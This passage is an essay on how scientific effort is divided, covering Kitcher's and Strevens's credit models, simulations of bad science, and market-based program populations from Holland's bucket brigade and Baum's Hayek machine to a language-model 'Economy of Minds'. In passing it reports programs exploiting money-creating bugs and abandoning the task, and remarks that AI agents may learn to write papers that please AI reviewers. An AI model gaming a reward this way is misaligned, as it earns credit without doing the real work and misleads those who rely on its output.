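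Polanyi took this as proof that a central authority can't effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science. One half-hearted exercise, which he had opposed from the start, is weak evidence for so broad a claim. But it does suggest that British chemistry had no existing ranking of its aims, as one would expect if those aims belonged to individual chemists.

### When opinion is wrong or captured

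Polanyi admits that scientific opinion can be mistaken and may suppress original work for a time. He thinks the risk is worth taking because, without a strong scientific opinion, cranks would fill the journals, and politics and business would interfere with appointments. But the more power scientific opinion has, the more harm its mistakes can do. In his account it controls university posts, journals and textbooks, and the people who share it decide who becomes a scientist. Because each field accepts the others' judgements at second hand, a mistake in one can also spread to people who can't check it.

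A state can also overrule scientific opinion by force, as the Soviet Union did when it backed Trofim Lysenko's claim that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life. According to Kaaronen, Soviet plant-breeding stations used approaches that the rest of the world had abandoned about forty years earlier. The authorities imprisoned, dismissed or executed thousands of scientists who objected.

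Polanyi remarks elsewhere that Western laboratories would severely discourage anyone who wanted to test the inheritance of acquired characteristics again. A young biologist might have found this similar to Soviet authority, since each discouraged an experiment. But Western biologists could in principle change one another's minds with evidence, while the Soviet authorities had political reasons for wanting Lysenko to be right.

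Capture can be much gentler than this. Polanyi thought it didn't matter who paid for research, as long as the money followed scientific opinion. Kaaronen argues that funders now favour targeted programmes and research with a measurable impact too heavily, at the expense of open exploration. Kaaronen doesn't object to outside influence as such, since academic freedom probably depends on public money and state protection. Scientists still choose their own problems, but from among those likely to win a grant.

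## Scientists working for credit: the models of Kitcher and Strevens

The scientists Polanyi describes follow the problems that excite them and judge one another by shared standards of merit. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked whether scientists with "baser motives", such as winning a prize, might do more for science than those who wanted only the truth.

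Kitcher worried that reasonable scientists would agree too much. If everyone weighs the evidence correctly and follows it, a tiny advantage for one theory will draw all the effort to that theory. In the 1920s and 1930s most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, because geophysicists had apparently shown that the forces required were impossibly large. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it anyway. On the evidence of the time du Toit was arguably unreasonable, but geology benefited from his work.

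Kitcher's main example is a molecule called VIM, for "very important molecule", whose structure chemists want to know. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess at the structure and build physical models of it. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them, and in Kitcher's example the chemists have still not found the structure.

### Ten chemists

For example, suppose there are ten chemists. If n of them use X-rays, that group finds the structure with probability 0.7n/(n+1). If m of them build models, that group finds it with probability 0.3m/(m+1).

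One way to read these formulas is that there is a 70% chance that X-rays can reveal the structure and a 30% chance that only models can. If a method can work, one person using it succeeds half the time and nine people succeed 90% of the time. Only one of the methods can work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two groups' chances. (Kitcher makes the same assumption to keep the algebra simple.)

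| X-rays / models | Community succeeds | Each X-ray chemist's chance of the prize | Each model-builder's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 63.6% | 6.4% | – |
| 9 / 1 | 78.0% | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| 8 / 2 | 82.2% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 7 / 3 | 83.8% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| 6 / 4 | 84.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 / 5 | 83.3% | 11.7% | 5.0% |

If all ten use X-rays, they succeed 64% of the time. The best split is six on X-rays and four on models, which succeeds 84% of the time. A seventh X-ray chemist would add 1.25 percentage points to the X-ray group's chance, but taking that person away from the models would lower the other group's chance by 1.5 points.

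Now suppose the chemists only want the prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist's chance of the prize is then the group's chance divided by the number of people in it:

X-rays: 0.7n/(n+1) ÷ n = 0.7/(n+1)

Models: 0.3m/(m+1) ÷ m = 0.3/(m+1)

The split settles when nobody can do better by switching. With eight X-ray chemists and two model-builders, each chemist has a 7.8% chance of the prize and would have 7.5% as the third model-builder. Each model-builder has a 10% chance and would have 7% as the ninth X-ray chemist, so nobody switches.

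No other split is stable. With seven chemists on X-rays and three on models, a model-builder can raise his chance from 7.5% to 7.8% by switching to X-rays. With nine on X-rays and one on models, an X-ray chemist can raise her chance from 7% to 10% by switching to models. Whatever split they start from, the chemists end up with eight on X-rays and two on models, and the community succeeds 82% of the time.

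The difference grows with the size of the community. If a hundred chemists all choose X-rays, the likelier method, the community succeeds 69% of the time, because the extra people can't help if X-rays don't work. If each chemist instead pursues the prize, 71 choose X-rays and 29 choose the other method, and the community succeeds 98% of the time.

Scientists competing for the prize fall short of the best split between methods because each newcomer takes part of her chance of winning from her colleagues. The eighth X-ray chemist has a 7.8% chance of the prize but raises the group's chance by only about one percentage point. She would add 2.5 points by building models instead, but she stays with X-ray work because switching would slightly lower her own chance.

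Kitcher's truth-seekers do badly partly because each wants to be using the method that gives the right answer, rather than wanting somebody to find it. A chemist who wanted somebody to find it would choose the method where she most improved the chance of success. Ten such chemists would split six and four and do better than the prize-hunters. Kitcher considers this kind of altruism but is more interested in what "imperfectly altruistic" people can achieve. In the example, ambition does nearly as well as pure altruism, which few people have.

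Ambition works less well when a method needs several people to make progress. A chemist who leaves the X-ray group on their own then has almost no chance of the prize, so nobody leaves and the whole community can stay stuck on one method. Kitcher's remedy is to let laboratory directors take their graduate students with them when they switch methods. The community still has no unified agent, but it does better if some small groups within it each have one person in charge.

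### Nothing for second place

Kitcher's prize goes to one person, and science treats discoveries somewhat like this. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and a rival who was days behind gets none. The philosopher Michael Strevens seeks to explain this rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any scheme for rewarding scientists as a way of spreading effort across research programmes for society's benefit, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well in some circumstances.

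Strevens mainly compares the rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their own project's chance of success. In the example above, Marge would produce the best split, because each chemist would join the project whose chance of success she would raise most.

Marge does less well if both methods can succeed, because it gives full credit for a second discovery of the same structure even though that discovery is worth little to society. Suppose that X-rays and models succeed or fail independently, with the same probabilities as before. The best split becomes seven and three, because the model-builders will often find what the X-ray chemists have already found. Under Marge, the split is still six and four.

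Suppose now that only the group that finishes first gets credit, that each member's share still depends on how much they added, and that either group is equally likely to be first if both succeed. Model-builders must then allow for the chance of being beaten, so one of them moves to X-rays and the split becomes seven and three. The gain is less than half a percentage point, so the example shows the direction of the effect rather than its importance.

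Losing a real race harms scientists less than it would under a strict priority rule. Stein (2021) used a public databank of protein structures to identify teams that had raced to solve the same structure. The losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish. They were 18% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal and received 20% fewer citations, but losing did little harm to their careers. A model in which the loser gets nothing therefore exaggerates how strongly the fear of being beaten affects a scientist's choice.

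### What the chemists have to know

Scientists competing for a prize can avoid a crowded method only if they know it is crowded. In the example, a chemist who doesn't know what the others are doing compares the chances she would have if she worked alone, 35% with X-rays and 15% with models. All ten chemists therefore choose X-rays, and the community's chance of finding the structure is again 64%. Building models would look better to a chemist only if she knew that at least three others were using X-rays.

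Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested this objection and one other by simulation in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*. They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a surface where distance represented how hard it was to communicate, and let each one see only the colleagues within a certain radius. When everyone could see everyone, the scientists divided themselves as Kitcher and Strevens predicted. With a radius of 12 units, about half the radius needed to see everyone, most chose the easier of two projects, although most should have worked on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project.

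Muldoon and Weisberg accept that a small field may come close to the ideal, and they give the search for the structure of DNA, the case behind Kitcher's story, as an example. They doubt that scientists in a large field know how many people are working on what. Sampling their acquaintances wouldn't help much, because scientists tend to know people who work on similar things.

Their other objection is that scientists don't know a method's chances of success, and that there may be no true figure to know, since a method either rests on sound assumptions or doesn't. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, never had any chance of understanding chemical reactions. A figure such as 70% can only describe how someone would bet, which varies from person to person.

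When the simulated scientists disagreed about how easy the projects were, between 1% and 7% of them ended up on the wrong project, depending on how much they disagreed. Limited vision had a much larger effect. With both problems at once, scientists who could still see a good part of the community crowded into the easier project even more than with either problem alone. The errors partly cancelled only when scientists could see very little, because some of those who couldn't see the crowd also underestimated the difficulty of the harder project. Muldoon and Weisberg think the priority rule would make the crowding worse, since it already favours the project more likely to succeed.

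Kitcher had already answered this objection by saying that the known probabilities idealise the ordinary feeling that too many people are doing the same thing. This seems to describe scientists accurately, but Muldoon and Weisberg's results suggest that a rough feeling may not be enough to produce the right division of labour.

Disagreement can also help. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that truth-seekers will spread out on their own if they disagree about which method is best. If three of the ten chemists wrongly believed that models were more likely to work, the community would split seven to three and do better than the prize-hunters, with no prize and no knowledge of what anyone else was doing. But if nine of them believed it, the community would do very badly.

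Viola adds that institutions determine much of the division of labor. Changing methods is hard for a trained scientist, so the most effective time to influence the division is when universities train and hire people. A hiring committee can decide that its department needs a model-builder, and Kitcher's model has no counterpart to that committee.

### Who decides what counts as winning

Kitcher's chemists agree on which molecule matters, what would count as finding its structure, and how much the prize is worth. *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* (De Langhe and Greiff, 2010) points out that this agreement requires a shared standard, and that a field may have several standards. A school of economists may consider a problem central while its rivals consider it confused. The prize for solving the problem then depends on how many people belong to the school. Members compete to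 solve the school's problems, but they all benefit when more people join.

In De Langhe and Greiff's model, scientists choose among five schools by adding their own preference for each school to c times its share of recent work, where c sets how much size matters. If c is zero, the schools stay about equal. If c is 0.75 and new scientists replace retiring ones, one school at a time rises to dominance, with more than 40% of the field, and later declines. If c is 1 or more, everyone ends up in one school and never leaves.

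In De Langhe and Greiff's model, small accidents at the beginning decide which school wins. Scientists avoid crowded schools in Kitcher's model but are drawn to them in this one, so competition for credit can produce the uniformity it was supposed to prevent. De Langhe and Greiff borrowed the mathematics from research on rival technologies, such as VHS and Betamax videotapes, and deliberately left out which school is right. Their model shows how a field can get stuck, but real schools also gain and lose members because their ideas work or fail.

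### What chemists choose

These models predict how scientists should divide themselves, and the biomedical chemistry literature gives some idea of how they actually do. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; final version in the *American Sociological Review*, 2015), used nearly 6.5 million abstracts to map which chemicals researchers had studied together. From 1983 to 2008, about 86% of the links between chemicals in new papers repeated an already published link. Another 12% connected known chemicals for the first time, and 2% involved a chemical new to the literature.

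These proportions hardly changed, even though the number of untried pairs of chemicals for every pair researchers had studied rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most of the untried pairs are surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues conclude that chemists still weren't taking full advantage of the new possibilities. They also fitted a model that treats the whole community as one imaginary scientist whose biases are fixed within each year, and found that this scientist's preference for familiar links rose sharply. In Kitcher's model, scientists competing for prizes would have moved away from the crowded areas.

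Citations partly explain this. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. A scientist who wanted only citations would therefore choose a new link over a repeat if it was at least 76% as likely to end in a published paper (8.38 ÷ 11.00), and a new chemical if it was at least 65% as likely. Foster and colleagues think risky projects succeed less often than this, so repeating known links would be expected to earn more citations.

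But then it is puzzling that anyone takes the risk. Winners of 137 scientific prizes, and scientists who wrote the most cited papers, used risky strategies more often than other scientists. Foster and colleagues infer that some people take risks in the hope of exceptional recognition. But failed projects leave no papers, so nobody knows how often risky work fails. Also, a chemist who was curious about a new compound would look the same in the data as one who wanted a Nobel Prize.

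In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), James Evans suggests funding researchers rather than projects, so that each can balance safe work against risky work, or rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs did. Both proposals would change the rules scientists compete under while leaving their motives the same.

### Who repairs the rules

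The philosopher David Hull wrote that scientists "need not be saints to contribute to science". Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, reply that writers like Hull looked only at science when it was going well. In psychology and other fields, many published findings have not been reproduced when other researchers repeated the studies. A common cause is that competition for credit encourages researchers to try several analyses and report the one that journals will print.

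Uygun Tunc and Pritchard compare three kinds of scientist. The "lawful good" scientist may enjoy recognition, but it doesn't affect how she collects or interprets data. If no reliable method exists, she suspends judgement or tries to develop one. The "chaotic good" scientist cares about both truth and promotion, so he uses whatever methods his field accepts. The "chaotic neutral" scientist wants only credit, and will cut corners or commit fraud when that would earn him credit. All three behave alike in a field with strict, sound standards, so an observer there could easily conclude that motives don't matter, but the three scientists behave differently when standards are weak.

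Some useful work earns almost no credit in any field. Reviewing a paper carefully takes days, and the reviewer is usually anonymous. Sharing data in a form others can use mostly helps rivals and critics.

The philosopher K. Brad Wray suggested that people who cared about truth designed the rules of science, and that credit-seekers could then follow them. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard answer that the rules need continual repair, because researchers keep finding ways around them and science itself keeps changing. The credit system, they argue, gives nobody a reason to make these repairs. They conclude that science needs "a significant proportion" of members who value truth for its own sake.

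The argument about repair is convincing, but it doesn't quite establish the conclusion. They don't say how large the proportion must be, and the failures of the present credit system don't show that every possible credit system would fail. Exposing bad research can also make a scientist famous, so repair is sometimes rewarded. The people who insist on repairs might also be outsiders, such as patients or funders, with a stake in reliable results.

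A 2018 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman compares scientists who want only truth, only credit, or both. According to the summary on PhilArchive, scientists who want both serve science best in many situations, though not all.

### Laboratories without aims

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath removed the motives altogether. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), they simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a fixed power, W, which is the chance that it confirms a true hypothesis, and a level of effort, e, which represents how careful it is. The chance that it mistakenly confirms a false hypothesis is

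W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, so they confirm 5% of false hypotheses. Careful work is slower, so a laboratory with an effort of 75 tests new hypotheses about five-eighths as often as one with the minimum effort of 1. Journals print every new positive result and no new negative ones.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested in 1,000 periods | 625 | 1,000 |
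| True hypotheses confirmed | 50 | 80 |
| False hypotheses confirmed | 28 | 600 |
| Publications | 78 | 680 |
| Share of publications that are wrong | 36% | 88% |

At each step the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. No laboratory plans anything or wants to publish, and none cheats. But hasty laboratories publish nearly nine times as much as careful ones, so their methods spread and effort falls toward its minimum. The hasty laboratory also confirms more true hypotheses than the careful one, but readers of the journals could not tell its 80 true results from its 600 false ones.

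Smaldino and McElreath then had the laboratories in their model repeat one another's studies. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still fell, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were repeats. Low-effort laboratories did worse on average, but a few escaped checking by luck, and these had the most publications and founded the new laboratories.

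They also looked for signs of this process in real research. Across 44 reviews of the behavioural sciences, covering about five decades, the average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. This didn't improve over the period, although statisticians complained about it throughout. The lack of improvement fits the model but doesn't prove it, since researchers may have lacked the money for larger samples.

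Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan applied the same approach to the priority rule. Morgan explained the appeal of evolutionary simulations in ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021): "We just create a world in which success is rewarded", and selection determines how the scientists behave. In their model, competing to be first favours lower-quality work. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* reports the surprising result that rewarding scientists for negative results can also lower the quality of research.

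Gode and Sunder's random traders also had no aims, and their market worked very well. The difference is in what the rules rewarded. The number on a buyer's card was exactly what the experimenters wanted the market to respond to, while a publication is only a sign that someone may have found something out. When publications are a poor guide to findings, laboratories without aims still follow publications, much as AI agents may learn to write papers that please AI reviewers. A laboratory head who cared about being right might accept fewer publications, but under Smaldino and McElreath's rules nobody would copy her laboratory.

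Scientists therefore don't all have to aim at truth, since Kitcher's prize-hunters find the structure of VIM more often than his truth-seekers do. But the prize-hunters have to want the prize enough to leave a crowded method, and the prize has to go to people who are right. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but the journal readers in Smaldino and McElreath's model can't.

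Kitcher and Strevens also take the problem and the list of methods as given. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) lets scientists start new theories as well as join existing ones. In this model, a theory becomes more attractive as more people work on it and less attractive as past work uses up its easy questions. Its appeal to a newcomer is (A + 1)^α / (P + 1), where A is the number of people working on it, P is the number of contributions so far, and α measures how much they gain from working together. A new theory always has an appeal of 1. A theory with 9 people and 99 past contributions has an appeal of 0.1 if α is 1, so a newcomer is ten times as likely to start a new theory as to join this one. If α is 2, its appeal is 1, and the newcomer is equally likely to do either.

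The model produces cycles in which theories rise, wear out and give way to others, without anyone directing the process. It gives a good account of when scientists should look for a new theory. But starting one takes no effort and always succeeds, because a new theory in the model is only a new colour on a grid, and the scientists never have to work out its content.

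## Programs that buy the right to act: from the Hayek machine to the Economy of Minds

Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories spread or closed according to how much they published, whether or not they had discovered anything. Some computer scientists have built populations of programs that spread or disappear according to how much money they hold, and have tried to arrange the payments so that a program can earn money only by helping to solve a problem. Like Gode and Sunder's random traders, these programs have no preferences. Unlike the traders, they aren't told what things are worth, so those values have to emerge from the population itself.

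### Paying the previous rule

A chess program may lose on move 40 because of a blunder on move 12. If it blames move 39, it will learn the wrong lesson. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier steps deserve the reward or blame for a later result. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) explains an early solution, the bucket brigade, which John Holland published in 1985.

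Holland's systems consisted of many simple rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". Every rule had a number called its strength, which worked like a bank balance. At each step, the rules that fit the situation bid a fixed fraction of their strength. The system picked one of them to act, and a higher bid gave a rule a better chance of being picked. The chosen rule paid its bid to the rule that had acted just before it, and the last rule in the sequence collected the reward from outside the system.

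Suppose three rules always act in the same order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. After each success, the last rule receives 50, a tenth of an outside reward of 500.

| | First rule | Middle rule | Last rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one success | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After two | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After three | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

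The last rule gains strength first. Its higher bids then strengthen the middle rule, whose higher bids strengthen the first. Grefenstette proves that if the same reward keeps arriving, all the rules in a chain settle at the same strength, which is 500 in this example. Each payment involves only two neighbouring rules, so the system doesn't need a record of the whole sequence.

However, the first rule has gained only 0.4 after three successes, and in a chain of a hundred rules the first would gain nothing until the hundredth success. *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* warned that the method might not reinforce long chains enough, and suggested ways to keep them short.

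### The Hayek machine

In practice, Holland's systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, attributed this to unclear ownership. Several rules could be active at once and share a reward, so a rule could make money by being active when the reward arrived, even if it had made things worse.

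Eric Baum had already designed a stricter economy in 1996, which he named the Hayek machine. According to Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, its prices learn to estimate the future reward from using each program, and a new program can enter only if it promises more than its direct competitors. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic describe, each round has three steps:

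1. Every program simulates what its own actions would do and estimates the value of the result. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder buys the whole world, in the sense of the puzzle in its current state, from the previous owner.
3. The new owner acts. It keeps any reward that follows, along with whatever the next owner pays.

A program with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy its starting capital and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Each program also pays a tiny tax on the computing it uses. The system deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

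Baum and Durdanovic recorded the bids in one game of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until a marked car can get out. The reward for solving this puzzle was 13.

| Program | Paid for the puzzle | Received | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | +0.62 |
| A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | +1.84 |
| A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | +4.53 |
| A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

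The bids rise as the puzzle gets closer to a solution, so the price measures progress even though no program is assigned to measure it. A1198 paid slightly too much in this game but was making money on others. Before taxes and the creators' shares, the four programs together gained 6.25, the reward of 13 minus the 6.75 that A1052 paid into the system at the start.

### Why the money has to add up

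In Baum's economy, everything has an owner, programs trade only voluntarily, and whatever one program pays, another receives. Baum and Durdanovic cite a 1988 paper by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler for these principles; Drexler later proposed Comprehensive AI Services.

If money only changes hands inside the group, the group can get richer only by collecting more reward from the world. A program that adds nothing can profit for a while at another's expense, but that other program then goes broke or loses its place to one that bids more carefully. Under these rules, and if programs accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the world pays the group. In the abstract of his 1998 *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence*, posted by the Emergent Epistemology Salon (2007), Baum compares this result to the theorem that competitive markets are efficient.

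The principle fails quickly when money can come from anywhere else. Bugs in the code created money more than once, and each time the programs came to exploit the bug and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When money left the system too fast, the economy collapsed into programs little better than random. A published false finding in Smaldino and McElreath's model is like money from a bug, because it rewards the laboratory even though nobody has learned anything.

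Property matters because it lets an owner refuse a bad sale. In the Hayek machine, the owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If the system instead chose the winner at random, with odds proportional to the bids, as Holland's did, owners would lose this protection. For example, a program that would finish the puzzle bids 9 for the world, and one that would wreck it bids 1. The wrecker then wins one time in ten, and the previous owner receives 1 instead of 9. If this could happen at every sale, a chain of a hundred sales would avoid a wreck about once in 38,000 attempts.

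Baum and Durdanovic ran this experiment. They changed only the way of choosing the winner, and the machine never solved a stacking puzzle with more than six blocks.

### Two hundred blocks

The machine did much better with the original rule. The puzzle, called Blocks World, has four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine can't touch the first stack. It has to build a copy of it on the second by moving one block at a time among the other three, then declare that it has finished. An exact copy earns a reward and anything else earns nothing. People find this easy, but a stack of 200 blocks in three colours can be arranged in about 10^95 ways, and copying one takes thousands of moves.

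The machine started from random code and one-block puzzles and learned for about a week. In its best run, it solved almost 90% of the puzzles with 200-block stacks. A neural network trained with a standard method became unstable above 8 blocks, even on an easier version of the task. Genetic programming, which evolves complete programs, solved puzzles with only up to 4 or 5 blocks.

The programs had specialized. Some, which Baum and Durdanovic call cleaners, removed blocks from a stack that had gone wrong near the bottom. About a thousand stackers each tried a different way of adding correct blocks, and the one that added the most usually won the auction. When the copy was complete, a closer outbid the stackers and declared the puzzle finished. Nobody had programmed these roles or told the machine to clear a bad stack before building on it.

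Baum and Durdanovic had given the machine a hint, though, a function that counts how many blocks are correct from the bottom up. Without this function, the machine put together a rough substitute and solved stacks of about 50 blocks. After a small change to the programming language, it found the exact function, but computing it was so slow that the machine reached only 20 blocks in a week.

This is some of the better evidence for the argument from precedent. A population of programs without concerns found which of the many possible measurements of four stacks of blocks mattered, because a stack with more correct blocks was worth more to the next buyer. That value came ultimately from the reward.

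The Hayek machine learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by chance. Its economy could select good programs only after random mutation had produced them.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace the idea's later history. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* gave the programs memory. Another version makes the winner pay the second-highest bid, and its designers proved that when no program can gain by changing its behavior, the whole population acts as well as possible.

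### The Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, replaced Baum's scraps of code with language models. All their agents run on one model, which doesn't change during training. An agent consists of two written instructions and two numbers:

- a trigger, which the model uses to decide whether this agent should try to act now;
- an action instruction, which says how to act;
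- a bid, which stays the same for as long as the agent exists;
- its current wealth.

In a programming task, for example, one agent's trigger tells it to wake up whenever another agent has written new code since the last evaluation. At each step every agent checks its trigger, and the highest bidder among those that answer yes gets to act. If the winner's bid is b and the task pays a reward r at that step, then

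winner's wealth ← winner's wealth − b + r

previous winner's wealth ← previous winner's wealth + b

The first winner pays its bid to "the house", since nobody has acted before it.

The Economy of Minds differs from the Hayek machine mainly in using fixed bids. In the Hayek machine, a program bid more for a better position. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model set bids and tying bids to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. Baum had found that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles.

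When a new agent first competes, the system sets its bid just above the highest rival bid, so the newcomer wins at least one auction and the system can test it. An agent that bids more than its work earns goes broke. One that bids much less gets rich, and the system makes mutated copies of it that bid slightly more and take over its work. Bids rise until new agents can no longer profit by entering, so the price approaches the value of the work even though no agent ever changes its bid.

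The system occasionally charges every agent rent between tasks, so an agent that never wins will also run out of money. Bankrupt agents are deleted and replaced. The language model writes each replacement's instructions either by varying those of a rich agent, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or by rewriting those of a failed agent to correct what went wrong, which they call exploration.

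Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids come close to the value of the best possible specialist, but the proof assumes that whenever bids are too low, there is some chance that a nearly ideal specialist will turn up. Finding such specialists is difficult, as finding cheaper processes was for Lange's managers. The Economy of Minds handles this better than the Hayek machine did because a language model's rewrite is much more likely to be useful than a random change to a program, an advantage that comes from the model, not the market.

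### Three purchases

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier each have $10 and bid $2, $5 and $8. They act in that order on a maths problem, and a correct answer pays $10.

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Planner pays the house $2 | $8 | $10 | $10 |
| Executor pays the planner $5 | $13 | $5 | $10 |
| Verifier pays the executor $8 | $13 | $13 | $2 |
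| The answer is right and pays $10 | $13 | $13 | $12 |

Only the verifier receives the payment for the task, but all three make a profit. The planner gains $3 because the executor bid enough to buy the problem in the state the planner left it, and the executor gains $3 in the same way.

If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses $8, while the planner and the executor still gain $3 each, even if the planner made the mistake. The verifier goes bankrupt after two wrong answers in a row. If nobody replaces it, the executor comes last and loses $5 each time, and once the executor is bankrupt too, the planner starts to lose money. Losses therefore also pass backwards, one bankruptcy at a time. Since the verifier bids $8 for a chance at $10, it needs to be right more than 80% of the time to stay in business.

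### Means and best runs

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. They usually started with agents that couldn't do the whole job alone, because each had only one tool or could write only a few sentences. They compared the results with those of "complete" agents that had no such limits.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agents ran on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and scored 15.9% before training. The headline result of 57.0% after training comes from the best run, compared with 51.9% for a single complete, unrestricted agent. The mean after training is 43.9%, which is a real gain over the starting score but lower than the single agent's score.

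The average is more favourable on the finance benchmark, which consists of questions about company filings. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy one at a time.

| Finance benchmark | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| One complete agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

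The test had only 20 questions, so each was worth five percentage points. Removing the auctions lowered the score by less than one question on average, removing exploitation by about four, and removing exploration by about five. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting and copying the agents. The auction, the most market-like part of the system, made the smallest difference. Money may still matter without auctions, because the system also uses wealth to choose which agents to copy and delete.

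The economy also did better on open-ended science questions, where it averaged 8.5% and its best run reached 20%. GEA, a rival system of agents that improve by sharing experience, averaged 1.8% with a best of 5%. When the task was to cut the cost of sending data between cloud computing centres, the economy reached an average cost of 673 over three attempts, compared with 930 for a single program-writing agent that had ten times as many tries.

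In one of the science runs, an agent that carried out derivations began with four general instructions. After several rounds of rewriting, it had eight, including one to count the equations and unknowns before starting. Its descendants used the same routine on physics, pharmacology and protein purification. As they checked more of their own work, the separate checking agents were triggered less often. One problem went through only three agents, while an earlier one had needed ten turns.

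### A pattern nobody supplied

The fourth test was chip design. A chip that runs a neural network has to divide the calculation among its processors and several levels of memory. Qi and colleagues used 24 layers of an image-recognition network, and the aim was to minimise energy use multiplied by running time. The economy averaged 39.3 on this measure, against 43.1 for a complete agent with the same model and 80.2 for DOSA, a specialised design program.

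The biggest gains were on layers that combine many channels over a small image. For these layers, engineers know that it helps to keep each running total in fast on-chip memory while adding to it. Qi and colleagues didn't put this pattern in the agents' instructions and paid only for designs that beat the previous record. The best designs used the pattern repeatedly, and on one layer the result was 37.5 times better than DOSA's.

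The pattern was new to the economy, but engineers already knew it, and the language model may well have seen it in its training text. The single agent, which had no market, also achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement over DOSA. So the economy may have mainly selected the pattern from what the model already knew, rather than discovered it. Selection is still useful, because an engineer can know many design patterns without knowing which one suits a particular layer.

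The triggers raise the same issue. At each step, a language model determines from the state of the work whether an agent has anything to contribute, and the auction then chooses among the agents that pass. The model has therefore done much of the sorting into relevant and irrelevant before the auction, using an ability it acquired from the human writing it was trained on.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether one agent would take over. They added a generalist with all four tools for the finance tasks. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists continued to grow. The generalist's instructions had filled up with general cautions, while the specialists' instructions had become more exact about one kind of mistake. This supports Drexler's expectation that services will stay divided, at least when every agent runs on the same model and has limited room for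 instructions.

The main limitation Qi and colleagues acknowledge is that only the instructions evolve. The underlying model never learns, so the agents may be unable to do a task that needs an ability the model lacks. Fixed bids are also a coarse measure of value, because an agent bids the same amount for an easy case and a hopeless one.

### Bankruptcy and death

An agent that loses its money disappears, so it has a stake in the outcome, like a firm that a rival can drive out of business. Living things are precarious in a stronger sense, because they also have to keep rebuilding themselves.

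Enactivists would deny that bankruptcy amounts to the same thing. Di Paolo requires an organism to register that it is in danger, but an Economy of Minds agent doesn't, so it can't respond. Its trigger and its actions depend on its instructions and the state of the task, not on its wealth, and its bid never changes, even when it is close to bankruptcy. The training program keeps the accounts, charges the rent and makes the copies, so the agent has no part in keeping itself going.

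The danger also exists only during training. When Qi and colleagues test a population, they switch off payments, rent and bankruptcy, and the agents work just as before, whereas a bacterium would stop swimming toward sugar if its metabolism were switched off. Even during training the losses can be temporary, because after a bankruptcy the system can restore the survivors' wealth and run the task again.

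Functionalists define a mental state by the job it does in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. They have no objection in principle to money doing the job of food, or rent the job of hunger. But here wealth does that job only from outside the agent, by determining which instructions the system copies and deletes. It has no effect on how an agent behaves while it exists. A functionalist could say that the population responds to losses, since it changes after them, but no single agent responds to them.

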